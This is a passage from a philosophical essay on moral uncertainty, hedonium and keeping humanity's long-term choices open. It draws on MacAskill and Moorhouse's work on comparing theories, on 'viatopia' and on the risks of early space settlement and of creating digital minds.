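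A critic can use this method to argue that no reasonable person is confident enough in hedonism to build hedonium. A hedonist who is nearly certain of her view will think the method wastes resources on goods that don't exist. But the method may also help her case, because the scores depend on a common scale that neither theory supplies. The example gave the best outcome on each theory 100 points. If she decided that ten times as much was at stake if hedonism is true, because a universe can hold so much pleasure, loops would score 500 and communities 110.

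MacAskill and Moorhouse show how much the scale can matter even among utilitarians. They take three utilitarian theories that differ in whether good and bad have limits, and compare two risky policies:

| Policy | Best future | Common-sense utopia | Extinction | Dystopia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety-focused | 5% | 90% | 5% | 0% |
| Upside-focused | 70% | 0% | 20% | 10% |

The same beliefs about morality can favour opposite policies, depending on how the three theories' values are put on a common scale. If the step from extinction to the best future is equally large in all three theories, the safety-focused policy is much better, and the upside-focused one is worse than extinction. If each theory's values have the same statistical spread, the two policies are nearly equal. If the theories are matched in pairs by the judgements they share, the upside-focused policy is better.

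MacAskill and Moorhouse reject the first method because it has an implausible implication. In the 1920s, astronomers discovered that the universe was vastly larger than they had thought. Under the first method, that discovery would have cut the influence of unlimited theories on choices about familiar outcomes to less than a billionth of what it was, even though size matters most under those theories. MacAskill and Moorhouse think the more plausible methods give unlimited theories more influence than limited ones. If they are right, moral uncertainty may be poor protection against hedonium, since classical hedonistic utilitarianism has no limit. Someone who also gave some weight to an unlimited theory of flourishing would be better protected, because its stakes could be as high.

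### Keeping the choice open

MacAskill's priority is reaching what he calls "viatopia", a state of the world from which society can find its way to a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. In viatopia, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions through careful reflection. He thinks committing now to one vision of the ideal future would be a great mistake.

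A hedonist should expect to lose little by waiting to choose a target. If the reachable resources could support pleasure for a billion years, a century of reflection would use up about one ten-millionth of that time, while choosing the wrong target could forfeit almost all the possible value. Waiting would also give scientists time to learn which physical systems can feel pleasure. She may still worry that someone else will claim the resources first. MacAskill and Moorhouse think that whoever settles space first may control nearly all the resources humanity can ever use, so waiting works only if rivals wait too.

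The period of reflection would already contain much of what a critic of hedonism values, because people would be arguing and deciding things together. But she has to accept that they might eventually decide she was wrong. If Sinhababu's argument convinced everyone after a century of debate, people could choose hedonium freely and thoughtfully.

Reflection may also fail to produce agreement. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if there are no objective moral truths, people who start from different values and reflect in different ways will probably reach different conclusions. If there are such truths, people may find them too alien to act on. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of someone who is buying their partner a birthday present but suspects that years of reflection would convince them to give the partner's interests no special importance. Most people would buy the present anyway.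 A long reflection might therefore end with the same disagreement, and people would still have to divide resources or weigh theories against one another.

Keeping the choice open also requires some firm decisions now. MacAskill lists several measures, including preventing autocracy after human-level AI arrives, making explicitly temporary commitments and slowing the rapid growth in AI capabilities. Building AI systems that people can correct and that are slow to change their values, as Dale and Saad recommend, would also help. But if one ruler controlled a correctable system, the choice would stay open only for that ruler.

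Creating large numbers of digital minds could also close off the choice. If the minds had moral status, people who came to regret creating them could not simply switch them off. If the minds also had votes, they could soon outnumber humans and decide the matter themselves. To leave both possibilities open, people would have to limit how many such minds anyone creates during the period of reflection. A hedonist would regret the pleasure lost to a century's delay, but by her own arithmetic the loss would be very small.
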